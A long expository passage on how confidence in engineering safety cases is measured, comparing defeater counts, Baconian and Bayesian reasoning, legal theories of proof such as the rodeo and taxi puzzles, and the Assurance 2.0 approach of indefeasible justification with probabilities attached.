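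Goodenough and his co-authors noticed the problem in 2012, when they wrote that the figure should reflect how likely or important each defeater is, and promised to study the question. In a 2013 paper that Graydon quotes, they decided that this was not essential, because developers would not list trivial defeaters just to raise their score. Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently. Most defeaters may be similar enough in importance that the differences do not matter in practice, but in 2016 he found no published evidence for this.

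His next objection is that the count ignores the order of the doubts. A test report might face five doubts. Two are serious: the testers may have used the wrong version or accepted wrong outputs. The other three are remote ways a computer could have corrupted the report. A team that eliminates the three remote doubts scores 3|5, while a team that eliminates the two serious ones scores only 2|5, although its evidence is much better. If the serious doubts came first in an agreed order, and a grade counted only an unbroken run of eliminated doubts from the start, the first team would score 0|5 and the second 2|5.

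The engineers would only need to agree on a ranking, not investigate the doubts in that order, but even agreeing may be difficult. Graydon points out that there is not always an empirical basis for deciding which of two defeaters matters more. For example, it is hard to say whether an incomplete specification is a more serious problem than an unrealistic simulator without investigating them first.

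Graydon also objects to comparing counts from different arguments. A count of 3|4 covers different doubts in an argument about testing than in an argument about a formal proof, so the two counts may represent very different amounts of uncertainty. For the same reason, a regulator cannot sensibly require every safety case to eliminate, say, 90% of its defeaters, a target that a developer could meet by splitting each easily eliminated defeater into several.

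Even two arguments for the same claim from the same evidence can have different counts. In the program with four blocks, execution starts at block 1, goes through either block 2 or block 3, and ends at block 4. The test ran blocks 1, 2 and 4. An analyst who lists a doubt for each block gets 3|4. The program has only two paths, and the test followed one, so an analyst who lists a doubt for each path gets 1|2.

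This example comes from Goodenough and colleagues, who use it to warn against comparing such figures. They point out that one doubt remains in either case. In a 2015 report, they advise practitioners to concentrate on the number of doubts that remain, because this represents the work still to do, rather than on the number or fraction eliminated.

This is better advice than relying on the fraction, but the number of remaining doubts also depends on how people divide them up. Suppose a larger program makes three choices in a row, each between two blocks. It has six such blocks and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. Two successful tests that make opposite choices every time will run all six blocks. An analyst who counts blocks then has no doubts left, while one who counts paths, and crosses one off only when a test has followed it, still has six. Yet the two tests have settled the claim, which is only that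 no block contains an error that appears every time it runs.

The advice also doesn't account for some doubts mattering more than others. A single remaining doubt could be about the wrong version of the software or about random bit flips.

### Turning the count into a curve

Duan and colleagues (2016), whose proposal Graydon describes, tried to convert the count into a form that probability calculations can use. They use a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They set α to the number of doubts eliminated and β to the number remaining.

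Under this proposal, resolving 4 of 5 doubts and resolving 8 of 10 both give a curve with an average of 0.8, but the curve for 8 of 10 is narrower. Duan and colleagues consider this right, because people have found and dealt with more doubts in the second case. The advice to look at remaining doubts favors the first case, which has one left while the second has two. Nobody can tell which case is stronger without knowing what the doubts are.

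The proposal measures uncertainty by the distance between the two points where the curve changes the direction in which it bends. Except where α or β is 1, as with 4 of 5, this distance is

2 ÷ (α + β − 2) × √[(α − 1)(β − 1) ÷ (α + β − 3)].

The uncertainty is 0.25 for a count of 8 of 10. If someone splits every doubt on the list into two without collecting new evidence, the count becomes 16 of 20 and the uncertainty falls to 0.18. The conversion therefore has the same fault as the count, and presenting the result as a statistical measure makes that fault harder to see.

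Beta distributions suit repeated trials of the same kind, such as randomly chosen demands on a protection system, where each success is further evidence about a single success rate. Doubts about a tool, a specification and a test report do not share a success rate. Treating each eliminated doubt as another success also returns to counting favourable instances, which Bacon wanted to replace.

### What remains useful

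Graydon does not rule out that the count could be useful. He asks its supporters to identify a benefit, show that using the count produces it, and show that the benefit outweighs the harm done when a higher figure stands for weaker support. He knew of no published study that had shown either. He also recommends renaming the count so that nobody mistakes it for Cohen's grade.

The safest use of the count is to track progress on a single map. If the list of doubts stays the same and the count rises from 5|8 to 6|8, the team has resolved one more doubt. The count can help a manager plan the remaining work, as long as nobody treats that change as one-eighth of the confidence required. A count of 0|8 is a clear warning that the team has resolved none of the known doubts.

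Grigorova and Maibaum propose using Baconian reasoning to measure how complete the evidence is. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this the weight of evidence, as distinct from the direction it points. An assessor who has answered seven of eight relevant questions, some unfavourably, has more complete evidence than one who has answered only three, all favourably. They suggest reporting weight as one of several confidence values. This avoids treating completeness as the chance that the system is safe, but a simple tally could still mislead if the one unanswered question is the most important.

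It is safer to compare two versions of a case by which doubts each has eliminated than by how many. If both versions face the same doubts, and the second has eliminated all those that the first has and one more, the second has made progress however important each doubt is. If each has eliminated a doubt that the other has not, someone has to judge which doubt matters more. A method by Hawkins and colleagues, which Graydon considers faithful to Bacon's and Cohen's kind of induction, leaves this to judgment. Its users list the gaps in their knowledge and argue that the remaining ones are acceptable, without calculating a score.

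Diemert, who has prepared and reviewed many assurance cases, also recommends using the remaining doubts to focus discussions about whether to deploy a system. In at least one project, doubts that emerged during eliminative argumentation delayed the deployment of high-risk infrastructure. Diemert attributes the delay to the nature of those doubts and does not mention their number.

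## Which theory of legal proof each resembles

Cohen applied his grades of support to trials as well as to science, opposing theorists who treat legal proof as a matter of probability. The puzzles that legal theorists use against each other's theories also apply to safety cases.

### Three theories of proof

The simplest theory is that a court should find a fact proved when its probability, given the evidence, passes a threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), this approach remains a minority view among legal scholars, though it gained ground in the second half of the twentieth century. Its supporters can derive the threshold from the costs of mistakes. Let p be the probability that a defendant is guilty, and suppose that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A court should then convict when

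p ÷ (1 − p) > 9,

which means when p is above 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil dispute over money, the threshold is 0.5.

The theory requires the probability of the claim given the evidence, which people easily confuse with the probability of the evidence given the claim. Suppose a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5% of unrelated people would also match. A juror who concludes that the blood is 95% likely to be the defendant's makes the same mistake as an engineer who concludes that a system has a 99% chance of meeting its target because it passed 4,603 tests. If the chance that the blood was the defendant's was 1% before the match, the match raises it only to about 17%.

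Under a second theory, a claim is proved when it has survived enough relevant tests. Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*, objected that the threshold theory makes the two sides divide a fixed quantity of merit. If the claimant's case has a probability of 0.6, the defendant's must have 0.4. Cohen proposed thinking of a trial as "a contest of case-strength", in which both cases can be strong or both can be weak. A rumour that the defendant spent the night in a bar is poor evidence that he did, but that doesn't make it good evidence that he was somewhere else. Defenders of probability reply that support should be measured by how much the evidence changes the odds, and a rumour hardly changes them in either direction.

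In *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation* (2008), Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that courts compare explanations. Each party offers an account of what happened, jurors may construct others, and the court chooses the one that best explains the evidence. A good explanation is consistent and simple, covers many different facts, fits what people already believe and avoids special assumptions. There is no formula for combining these virtues. The theory is called "relative plausibility" because the quality of an explanation depends on its rivals. For example, an owner finds her necklace in the maid's pocket. If everyone agrees that somebody stole it, "the maid stole it" is a good explanation. If the maid says it was a gift, the discovery is much weaker evidence of theft, because a gift would explain it too.

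The two theories that are easiest to state as rules treat the usual standards of proof as follows.

| Standard | Probability threshold | Relative plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence (most civil cases) | Above 0.5 | The claimant has the better explanation |
| Clear and convincing evidence (some weighty civil cases) | About 0.75 to 0.8 | The claimant's explanation is clearly and convincingly better |
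| Beyond a reasonable doubt (criminal cases) | Above 0.95, for example | There is a plausible explanation that includes guilt and none that is consistent with innocence |

Phrases such as "clearly and convincingly better" are vague, but Pardo and Allen reply that the legal standards are vague too, and that choosing a percentage replaces those standards instead of explaining them. They cite a survey in which federal judges in New York put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at between 76% and 90%.

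Pardo and Allen's later article, *Relative Plausibility and its Critics* (2018), drew twenty published commentaries. One of them, *The case for relative plausibility theory*, called the theory the most valid, though sketchy, description of how ordinary jurors reason, but only a promising start as an account of how courts should reason. How courts should reason matters more for safety cases, since there is no reason to copy jurors' habits for their own sake.

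### One witness under each theory

In Schum's example, as Graydon sets it out, three steps lead from a witness's report to the event. She must be truthful, meaning that she believes what she says. She must be objective, meaning that she bases her belief on what she saw and not on what she expected or wanted. Her observation must also be accurate.

Suppose the witness testifies that a traffic light was red when a car went through it. On the threshold theory, a court needs to know how likely she is to be right. If each of the three steps is 95% reliable and the prior probability of red was 50%, the probability that the light was red is about 86%. That is enough for a civil claim but not for a criminal conviction if the threshold is 95%.

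On Cohen's theory, as Schum extended it, the court asks questions about the witness at each step. Does she have a stake in the outcome? Did she give the police the same account? Had another bystander told her that the car "jumped the light" before she formed her own view? Could she see the light from where she stood? Each favourable answer removes one way the testimony could mislead, while the ways covered by unanswered questions remain open. Schum acknowledged that people would argue about which questions matter most and whether the answers favoured the witness.

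The 86% could be an average for witnesses about whom the court knows nothing, or the court's view of this witness after long cross-examination showed that she was honest and careful but was looking into the sun. The threshold theory treats these situations alike. Cohen's theory separates them, because in the first nobody has asked any of the questions. But the court cannot tell from a list of answered and unanswered questions how often it would be wrong to believe such a witness, which someone choosing a standard of proof would want to know.

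If a witness testifies that the light was red, a court using relative plausibility would ask what best explains her testimony. That the light was red is a good explanation until the defence offers another, such as that she is the claimant's sister. The questions that matter depend on what the other side argues.

### Two elements at 0.7

In most civil claims, the claimant has to prove several things, which lawyers call elements. Suppose she must show that the driver was negligent and that the negligence caused her injury. She establishes each with a probability of 0.7. Each passes the 0.5 threshold, but if the two are independent, the probability that both are true is

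0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Courts generally tell jurors to consider whether the claimant has proved each element, so she should win, even though her claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. Pardo and Allen add that under this rule a claimant with probabilities of 0.6 on both elements wins with a combined probability of 0.36, while one with 0.9 and 0.5 loses with 0.45.

A supporter of thresholds can apply the 0.5 to the whole claim. Each element then needs a probability of about 0.707 for two elements, 0.794 for three and 0.841 for four. Pardo and Allen object that this makes the burden depend on how the law defines a claim. If the law adds two elements that have nothing to do with the injury, the claimant needs stronger proof of the injury.

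The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed comparing the claimant's full account with each alternative separately, which gives the following.

| Account | Probability |
|---|---|
| Negligent, and caused the injury | 0.49 |
| Negligent, but did not cause the injury | 0.21 |
| Not negligent, but caused the injury | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.09 |

The claimant's account is now more than twice as probable as any other, so she wins. Rafal Urbaniak objects that the defendant needs only one element to be false. The three alternatives together have a probability of 0.51, and probability theory doesn't require a court to consider them separately.

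Cohen avoids the puzzle because on his scale a conjunction gets the lower of its two elements' grades. If both elements have survived enough tests, so has the claim that both are true. But the chances of error still accumulate. A court that found for the claimant in 100 cases like this one would be wrong in about 51 of them, whatever grades it had assigned.

Pardo and Allen hold that jurors first choose between whole accounts and then check whether the winning account contains every element. This describes jurors well and avoids multiplying probabilities, but Dale Nance, another legal scholar, raises an objection. In his example, a driver is negligent only if the light was red. The claimant argues that it was red and the defendant that it was green. The jury gives red a probability of 0.42, green 0.30 and yellow 0.28. Red is the best single explanation, yet the driver was probably not negligent.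 Pardo and Allen answer that the jury should compare "red" with "green or yellow", because the law treats the last two alike. But the law also treats Cheng's three alternatives alike, since the claimant loses under all of them. If the jury groups them for the same reason, it is back to comparing 0.49 with 0.51. Pardo and Allen could reply that a defendant normally has to commit to one story, and that the court should compare the stories it hears. That may be fair to both parties, but the comparison no longer shows whether the claim is probably true.

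The counterpart in a safety case is a top claim that requires many narrower claims to be true. Suppose specialists review 14 such claims, and the regulator accepts each one when they are 95% confident in it. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 14 are true is

0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

The regulator has accepted every part of a case in which at least one part is probably false. The threshold theory has the best answer to this problem, which is to set the confidence required for the top claim and work backwards. To be 95% confident that all 14 parts are true, the regulator needs about 99.6% confidence in each. This looks unfair to a claimant in court, but it is normal in engineering, because a system with more ways to fail needs better evidence about each of them. No law requires a regulator to accept the whole case because it has accepted the parts.

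A confidence map handles this puzzle badly, for the same reason that Cohen's theory does. If an author marks 14 doubts "assumed OK" and each assumption has a small chance of being wrong, the map looks the same as it would if all 14 assumptions were certain.

### The spectators who did not pay

Cohen's best-known puzzle concerns a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. No tickets were issued, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator, A, for the price of admission. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501, so on the threshold theory A should lose. The same reasoning applies to every other spectator, so the organisers could collect 1,000 admission fees even though they accept that 499 people have already paid. The probability is much higher in another version, in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, one takes no part, and the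 prosecution charges one of the 100 at random. The probability of guilt is 0.99, but few people would convict.

The threshold theory minimises the number of mistakes in the rodeo case, since the court makes 499 mistakes if it finds all 1,000 spectators liable and 501 if it finds none liable. Some supporters accept this result and argue that people trust eyewitnesses too much and statistics too little.

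Most look for a way to avoid it. One proposal is that such thin evidence is suspicious, so a court should lower the probability or refuse to decide until it sees the evidence it would normally expect. That works when a party has failed to investigate, but at the rodeo there is nothing more to find and nobody is to blame. Another proposal is that the prospect of a lawsuit gives spectators no extra reason to buy admission if they will have to pay damages either way. A related argument is that the organisers would have the same figures against A if A had paid. Christian Dahlman makes the point about incentives but disputes the conclusion that the figures therefore carry no weight.

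Cohen answers that the court has not tested any claim about A. Neither side has a case of any strength, so the organisers, who brought the suit, have not proved theirs. He quotes a Massachusetts judge who wrote in 1940 that if most of the current year's cars are coloured, this does not justify finding that a particular undescribed car is coloured rather than black.

The main objection to Cohen's answer is that all evidence depends on what usually happens. A court believes an eyewitness partly because people in her position are usually right, which is also a statement about a group. Some American appellate courts have upheld convictions that rested almost entirely on a DNA match from a database search, and the strength of such a match comes from a statistic about how rare the profile is. Smiciklas, of Northwestern University's law school, argues that American law does not generally reject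 bare statistics, and that reliable ones can be enough for a verdict. If so, theorists can learn less about courts from the rodeo example than they have assumed.

Pardo and Allen can say that the figures are explained equally well whether A paid or not, in which case the party with the burden of proof loses. Their discussion of the taxi problem shows the risk of relying on explanation alone. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a Blue cab caused an accident. Bayes' rule gives a 41% chance that the cab was Blue, but people typically answer 80%, ignoring the proportions of cabs. Pardo and Allen defend that answer because a Green cab's involvement would not explain why Green owns most of the cabs, and because the street in question may have a different mix. The second reason is a good one, but if the citywide figures do apply,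 the witness will say "Blue" in 29 of every 100 such accidents and be wrong in 17 of those 29.

A safety case can resemble the rodeo. Suppose a company has written control software for 1,000 plants, a different program for each, and 990 of the programs turned out to meet their reliability targets. The company now asks a regulator to approve another program, with this record as its only evidence. The regulator can reasonably be about 99% confident that the new program meets its target, but still has good reason to refuse. Nobody has examined the program, and the record would be the same if the programmers had been careless this time. Approval on these terms would also give them little reason to be careful. On a confidence map, every specific doubt about the new program would be open.

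The regulator should react differently if the company makes valves and claims that fewer than 2% of those from its production line will fail. This claim is about the whole group, so the record of earlier valves bears directly on it. Many safety claims are like this, so engineers have less reason than courts to distrust statistics. There is no counterpart to A, who has a right not to lose money because of what other people did.

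Unlike Cohen's theory, the threshold theory also helps a regulator estimate how many approved programs will miss their targets. A regulator who approved 1,000 programs on the company's record should expect about ten to do so, just as the rodeo's organisers know that they are collecting 499 fees twice. The regulator needs that number because ten poor programs might be tolerable in coffee machines but not in reactors.

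### Which theory fits which kind of confidence

Quantified confidence closely resembles the threshold theory. In both, an assessor has a degree of belief in a claim, updates it with Bayes' rule and acts when it is high enough given the harm at stake. In both, it is also unclear what probability to start from. The presumption of innocence suggests that jurors should begin with a low probability of guilt, but nobody can say whether that means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The worst-case priors of conservative Bayesian inference are a kind of presumption against the system and in favour of the people it might harm, which the developer has to overcome with evidence.

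In eliminative argumentation, as in Cohen's theory, a claim gains support by surviving tests, but eliminative argumentation does not rank the tests as his theory does. In that respect it is closer to the criminal standard, under which jurors ask whether any reasonable doubt remains and do not rank the doubts the prosecution has removed.

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner's account of legal standards is closer still. On her view, proof requires ruling out every relevant possibility of error, including relevant possibilities that are improbable. Engineers who draw confidence maps make the same kind of distinction when they check the software version, even though testers are usually careful, but ignore random bit flips. Neither courts nor engineers have a precise rule for deciding which possibilities are relevant. One American court declined to define reasonable doubt because "jurors know what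 is reasonable", and an author who marks a doubt "assumed OK" similarly trusts the reader's judgment.

Defeater-based confidence resembles the criminal standard only in part. One reasonable doubt is enough for an acquittal, however many others the prosecution has removed, but engineers often operate systems despite remaining doubts that they consider serious enough to record. A safety case with seven of eight doubts removed (7|8) has not been proved beyond a reasonable doubt unless someone can explain why the last doubt is unreasonable. If nobody can, a regulator who accepts the case is applying a lower standard and should know that.

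Neither school practises relative plausibility. An ordinary safety case contains one account, written by the organisation that wants approval, and no opposing party offers a rival account of why the system is dangerous. A reviewer, human or AI, could write one, but the usual process does not require it. McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, suggest a partial substitute. An engineer who cites a piece of evidence should imagine an intelligent, well-informed opponent who accepts the evidence but rejects the conclusion, and ask what else that opponent must believe. If the evidence is a rock on the floor behind a broken window, the opponent might believe that the rock was there before the window broke. The engineer then adds the premise that it was not. This is a good way to find defeaters, but the opponent is imaginary and has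 no evidence of their own, and nobody compares two complete accounts at the end.

The criminal part of Pardo and Allen's theory comes closest to eliminative argumentation, since a jury must acquit if any plausible explanation is consistent with innocence. The philosopher Larry Laudan pointed out that a jury may then have to acquit even if it thinks guilt explains the evidence best, so it is no longer choosing the best explanation. Pardo and Allen agree, and attribute this to the criminal standard itself.

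A purely comparative standard would be unsafe for engineering. Pardo and Allen imagine a trial in which the claimant's account has a probability of 0.4 and two defences have 0.1 each. They think the claimant should win, because the parties have offered nothing better. A regulator who reasoned this way would approve a reactor with a 60% chance of being unsafe because its critics disagreed about what was wrong with it. Comparison is more useful after a failure, when investigators have an event to explain and several possible causes.

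### Which way the evidence points and how much there is

Perhaps the two schools are answering different questions. Nance built a theory of legal proof on Keynes's distinction between the weight of evidence, or how complete it is, and the direction in which it points. In *The Weights of Evidence* (2012), he argues that weight matters for one decision, whether the evidence is ripe for a decision on the merits. He would normally leave that decision to the judge. Once the evidence is ripe, the court can decide the merits by probability, by relative plausibility or in some other way. His book *The Burdens of Proof* works out what this means for the evidence a party must produce. On this view, an assessor's probability indicates the direction of the evidence, and open defeaters indicate its weight.

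Suppose a regulator is 90% confident in each of two systems. Engineers have run every feasible test on the first, and the remaining 10% reflects a rare combination of faults that nobody can reproduce. They have never tested the second system's startup, but nine out of ten similar systems start up correctly, and a week-long test would settle the matter. The regulator should decide about the first system now and wait a week for the second. The regulator could see this difference from a list of open doubts, but not from the two 90% figures.

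Nine in ten similar systems pass, so 90% is the right degree of belief about the second system, even without the startup test. Some theorists would lower the number when evidence is missing, but reducing it to 70% would misstate the risk in order to signal a gap. An assessor can instead use probability theory to represent the gap, by calculating how much the startup test is likely to change the confidence and therefore what the test is worth. To do this, the assessor must first identify the missing test, which is the purpose of a search for defeaters.

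Some defeaters show direction as well as weight. If the same system has failed three times in 200 real demands at another plant, that is evidence against the claim and should lower its probability. If engineers have not analysed part of the code, that is a gap in the evidence. Both might appear as open boxes on a confidence map, so a regulator who wants to use the map to judge weight has to separate them. The distinction between rebutting and undermining defeaters only partly helps, because a rebutting defeater may be only a possibility that nobody has checked.

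Weight also needs a standard of completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Nance's standard as the evidence that one would reasonably expect from a conscientious investigation. *Weight of Evidence* connects the concept to policy choices about how much accuracy in litigation is worth. Nance's standard suits safety cases better than the rodeo example, where nobody is at fault for the missing evidence. A developer who has not run a feasible test usually chose not to, and a regulator can send the case back. The standard gives less guidance about claims such as one failure in a billion hours, because the most informative test would last longer than recorded history, and a regulator who waited for complete evidence would never approve an airliner.

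### Where the comparison fails

A trial concerns an event that has already happened. A court may have to decide whether a traffic light was red, and it cannot stage the accident again to find out. A safety claim usually concerns how often something will happen, and engineers can often create more evidence by running more tests. A claim such as "95% sure that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands" contains two quantities, a confidence level and a failure rate, where a court normally needs only one. Unlike a finding about a past event, a safety claim may also become false after the regulator accepts it, because someone changes the software or uses it in new conditions.

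Trials also have two sides, each with a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's case. If the defendant's lawyer raises no doubt about a point, the court can reasonably treat that silence as some evidence that there was little to say. In a safety case, the organisation that benefits from approval usually writes both the doubts and the answers, and the people who would suffer in an accident seldom take part. Silence about a possible defect is therefore much weaker evidence that the defect does not exist, and an "assumed OK" deserves less trust than a point that an opposing lawyer has chosen not to contest.

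Finally, a trial must end in a verdict, so the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced or too thin. A regulator can instead ask for another test, limit where the system operates, or accept a weaker claim, as the regulators did at Sizewell B when they settled for 1 in 1,000. Open doubts are more useful to a regulator than to a jury, because the regulator can use each one to decide what to do next. But waiting can also cause harm. If a hospital keeps using an old infusion pump while a regulator investigates doubts about a safer one, patients bear the risk of the old pump.

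## Using both: indefeasible justification with a probability attached

Assessors who follow Assurance 2.0 use both defeaters and probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby give one historical example of what can go wrong with words and one with numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers were seriously worried about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

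The assessors search for defeaters and resolve them, check that the argument is logically sound, and only then calculate a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report puts the logical check first in one place and the search for defeaters first in another. The order of these two steps matters little, because a defeater often exposes a gap in the logic, and closing the gap can raise new doubts. The probability always comes last, so that the assessors don't calculate a high probability for an unsound argument. If the calculation reveals a weak point they had missed, they may have to start again.

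In the logical check, assessors treat the argument as an informal proof. At each step, the narrower claims must together guarantee the claim above them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if they only make that claim likely, something is missing or the step is wrong. The safety case's author should then find the missing claim or, if that is impossible, record the gap as a doubt.

### Indefeasible justification

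To pass these checks, the justification must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. Rushby concedes that the realistic version of this standard is weaker, requiring only that nobody can imagine such information. Bloomfield and Rushby also use the standard to decide when developers and reviewers can stop work.

The idea of indefeasible justification comes from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers since Plato have analysed knowledge as justified true belief, but some beliefs fit that description and still don't seem to be knowledge. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two o'clock. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Edmund Gettier made the problem famous in 1963 with two cases of the same kind. One response is to require that the justification have no defeaters.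 In Alice's case, the defeater is the fact that the clock had stopped, because learning it would take away her reason for believing that it is two o'clock.

The same thing can happen to a safety case. Suppose the report of 4,603 successful demands is accurate, but the testers ran an earlier version of the software. The installed version happens to meet the target too. The claim is true and the reviewers had good reason to accept it, but they would lose that reason if somebody checked the version number. The plant is safe by luck, and a regulator who keeps approving systems on evidence like this will eventually approve one that misses its target.

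In a harder example, someone sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin was in the library. Her statement would defeat the witness's justification, but she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. The definition therefore has to disregard defeaters that are themselves defeated. Since any defeater might have a further defeater, this seems to lead to an infinite regress. Rushby takes a different approach from the philosophers here, because engineers need well-justified beliefs more than they need a definition of knowledge.

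Engineers still have to deal with misleading doubts. If a regulator receives an anonymous letter claiming that the testers faked their results, the letter may be a lie, but the regulator cannot know that without investigating. Rushby argues that such doubts are quick to dismiss when a case is indefeasible, because its developers have already considered them and recorded the answers. That is a good reason to keep detailed test records. Recorded answers do not help with a doubt that nobody considered, and a team with little imagination will sooner reach the point where it cannot think of any more doubts.

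Even a case that its reviewers judge indefeasible may deserve less than full confidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* that this is a human judgment and may rest on a hazard analysis that nobody can declare perfect. The probability expresses how far to trust that judgment. Rushby gives the example of assessors who are 90% confident that an aircraft type has no faults. If they approve ten types at that level of confidence, they should expect one of them to have faults, although all ten cases passed the same review.

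### How much a piece of evidence adds

Assessors first separate what the evidence is from what it means. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because these figures came only from planes that had survived, they suggested that a plane could fly home with a damaged fuselage, while many of those hit in the engines had not come back. Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armour where there were no holes. Bloomfield and Rushby use the story to show why "the fuselage has more damage" and "armour on the fuselage would save more planes" need separate justifications.

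The next step is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. A formula that expresses how strongly evidence supports a claim is called a confirmation measure. One that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking is

log [P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)].

It is positive if the evidence supports the claim, negative if the evidence counts against it, and zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false.

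Evidence that looks favourable can count against a claim. Good gives an example with two possible worlds, each containing a million birds that are not ravens. The first world also has 100 ravens, all black, while the second has 1,000 black ravens and one white one. Someone picks a bird at random and it is a black raven. This is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black.

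The Bayesian network for software testing, described earlier, shows why the comparison matters. Under its invented probabilities, correct software passes the test 98.53% of the time and incorrect software passes 33.07% of the time. Passing is therefore only about three times as likely for correct software:

0.9853 ÷ 0.3307 ≈ 2.98.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this ratio. The network starts with a 98.5% probability that the software is correct, or odds of about 66 to 1. A pass raises the odds to about 197 to 1, or a probability of 99.49%. Assessors who started with a very different probability would reach very different conclusions from the same test.

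| Confidence before the test | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|
| 98.5% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 96% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 25% |

The network also gives a 59% probability that the software is correct even if it fails the test, so an assessor who accepted these numbers would think it more likely correct than not whatever the result. A regulator who saw only the 99.49% would not know this and might think that the software had passed a demanding test. By comparison, a system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands is about 63 times as likely to pass the test of 4,603 demands as one that fails on 1 in 1,000.

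In Bloomfield and Rushby's version with a specification suited to testing, the final probability rises only from 99.49% to 99.85%, but the ratio rises from 3 to about 7.5. The probability that the software is correct after a failed test drops to 36%. Someone deciding whether to pay for the better specification would learn more from the ratio than from the final probability.

Confirmation measures can rate the same evidence differently. Keynes proposed the logarithm of the probability after the evidence divided by the probability before it. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that an expert who moves from "neutral" (0.5) to "confident" (0.9) gives a value of 0.26, which they call lukewarm. They expect the different measures to agree when evidence is strong, but if a claim starts at 98.5%, even a test that no incorrect software could pass would score less than 0.01 on Keynes's measure, because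 the probability can rise by only 1.5 percentage points. Good's measure suits such claims better, but it requires the assessor to say how often incorrect software would pass the test, and so to have some idea of how bad incorrect software tends to be.

Evidence can also support a claim without supporting everything that follows from it. Learning that a playing card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the probability that the card is red is still one half. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want evidence for each part of a joint claim. A passed test may support "the specification is right and the program follows it" without providing any evidence about whether the specification is right.

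They use similar reasoning to decide what evidence to collect next. If E₁ is a passed test and E₂ is further evidence for claim C, then

P(C | E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ | E₁).

E₂ adds the most confidence when, given E₁, it would be unlikely unless the claim were true. After many successful tests, another success would be expected even if the claim were false, so a different method, such as static analysis, usually adds more.

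### Which doubts can stay

Some defeaters remain after every attempt to remove them. For example, engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults and have good historical evidence that two is enough, but a third fault is always possible. Bloomfield and Rushby judge such residual doubts by their risk and, in their 2025 report, sort them into four classes.

| Class | Risk | Example or consequence |
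|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt is above the acceptable threshold | Engineers must remove or reduce it |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Warnings from static analysis that people have to review |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose total risk is below the threshold | Ten such warnings, perhaps, but not 100 |
| Negligible | Even many together are below the threshold | Warnings about programming style |

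A finished case may contain only manageable and negligible doubts. The number of warnings matters. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 1 in 100, the chance that they have wrongly dismissed at least one is about 10% with ten warnings and 63% with 100.

The logical check then ignores the residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is odd, since they become confident that there are no faults by setting aside the doubts that might reveal some. They justify it by arguing that the risk is too small to matter. But somebody must estimate that risk and judge whether each piece of evidence is strong enough before the argument can pass. Judgments of probability therefore enter well before the final stage, and only the calculation for the whole argument is left until then.

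### The risk if the argument is wrong

Assessors can use the final probability to estimate the overall risk, as in the earlier example of the engineer who was 90% sure of a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby give the general formula, citing guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency:

R = P(ok) × R(ok) + (1 − P(ok)) × R(not ok).

P(ok) is the probability that the argument is right, R(ok) is the risk if it is, and R(not ok) is the risk if it is not. Suppose assessors are 95% confident in an argument that a protection system fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, and think it would fail on 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is

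0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595,

or about 1 in 1,700. The engineers could now try to halve any one of the three quantities behind this figure.

| Improvement | Chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,700 |
| Halve the failure rate if the argument is right | 1 in 1,800 |
| Halve the doubt about the argument, to 2.5% | 1 in 2,900 |
| Halve the failure rate if the argument is wrong | 1 in 2,900 |

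Making the system better at what the argument already covers hardly helps. Rechecking the argument would be more useful, as would adding a simple backup that limits the damage if the argument is mistaken.

R(not ok) is hard to estimate because we can't predict how badly a system will perform from the fact that its argument is mistaken. The estimate has to come from another source, such as realistic testing. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that industries have made opposite assumptions about it. Early nuclear regulators in effect gave the argument no credit and relied on tests to show that even a faulty system would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that there were no faults, a limit of 1 in 100 for a faulty system would have been enough, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Testing for that limit at the same 99% confidence level takes 459 demands instead of 4,603.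 Aviation rules seem to be based on the assumption that a faulty system is certain to fail, which would require a doubt of no more than one in a billion. Bloomfield and Rushby call that completely implausible.

They add that this comparison is simplified, because it treats the two judgments as independent. A misunderstanding of how the plant works could make both the argument wrong and the tests unrealistic. R(not ok) would then be too low in the case where it matters, when the argument is wrong.

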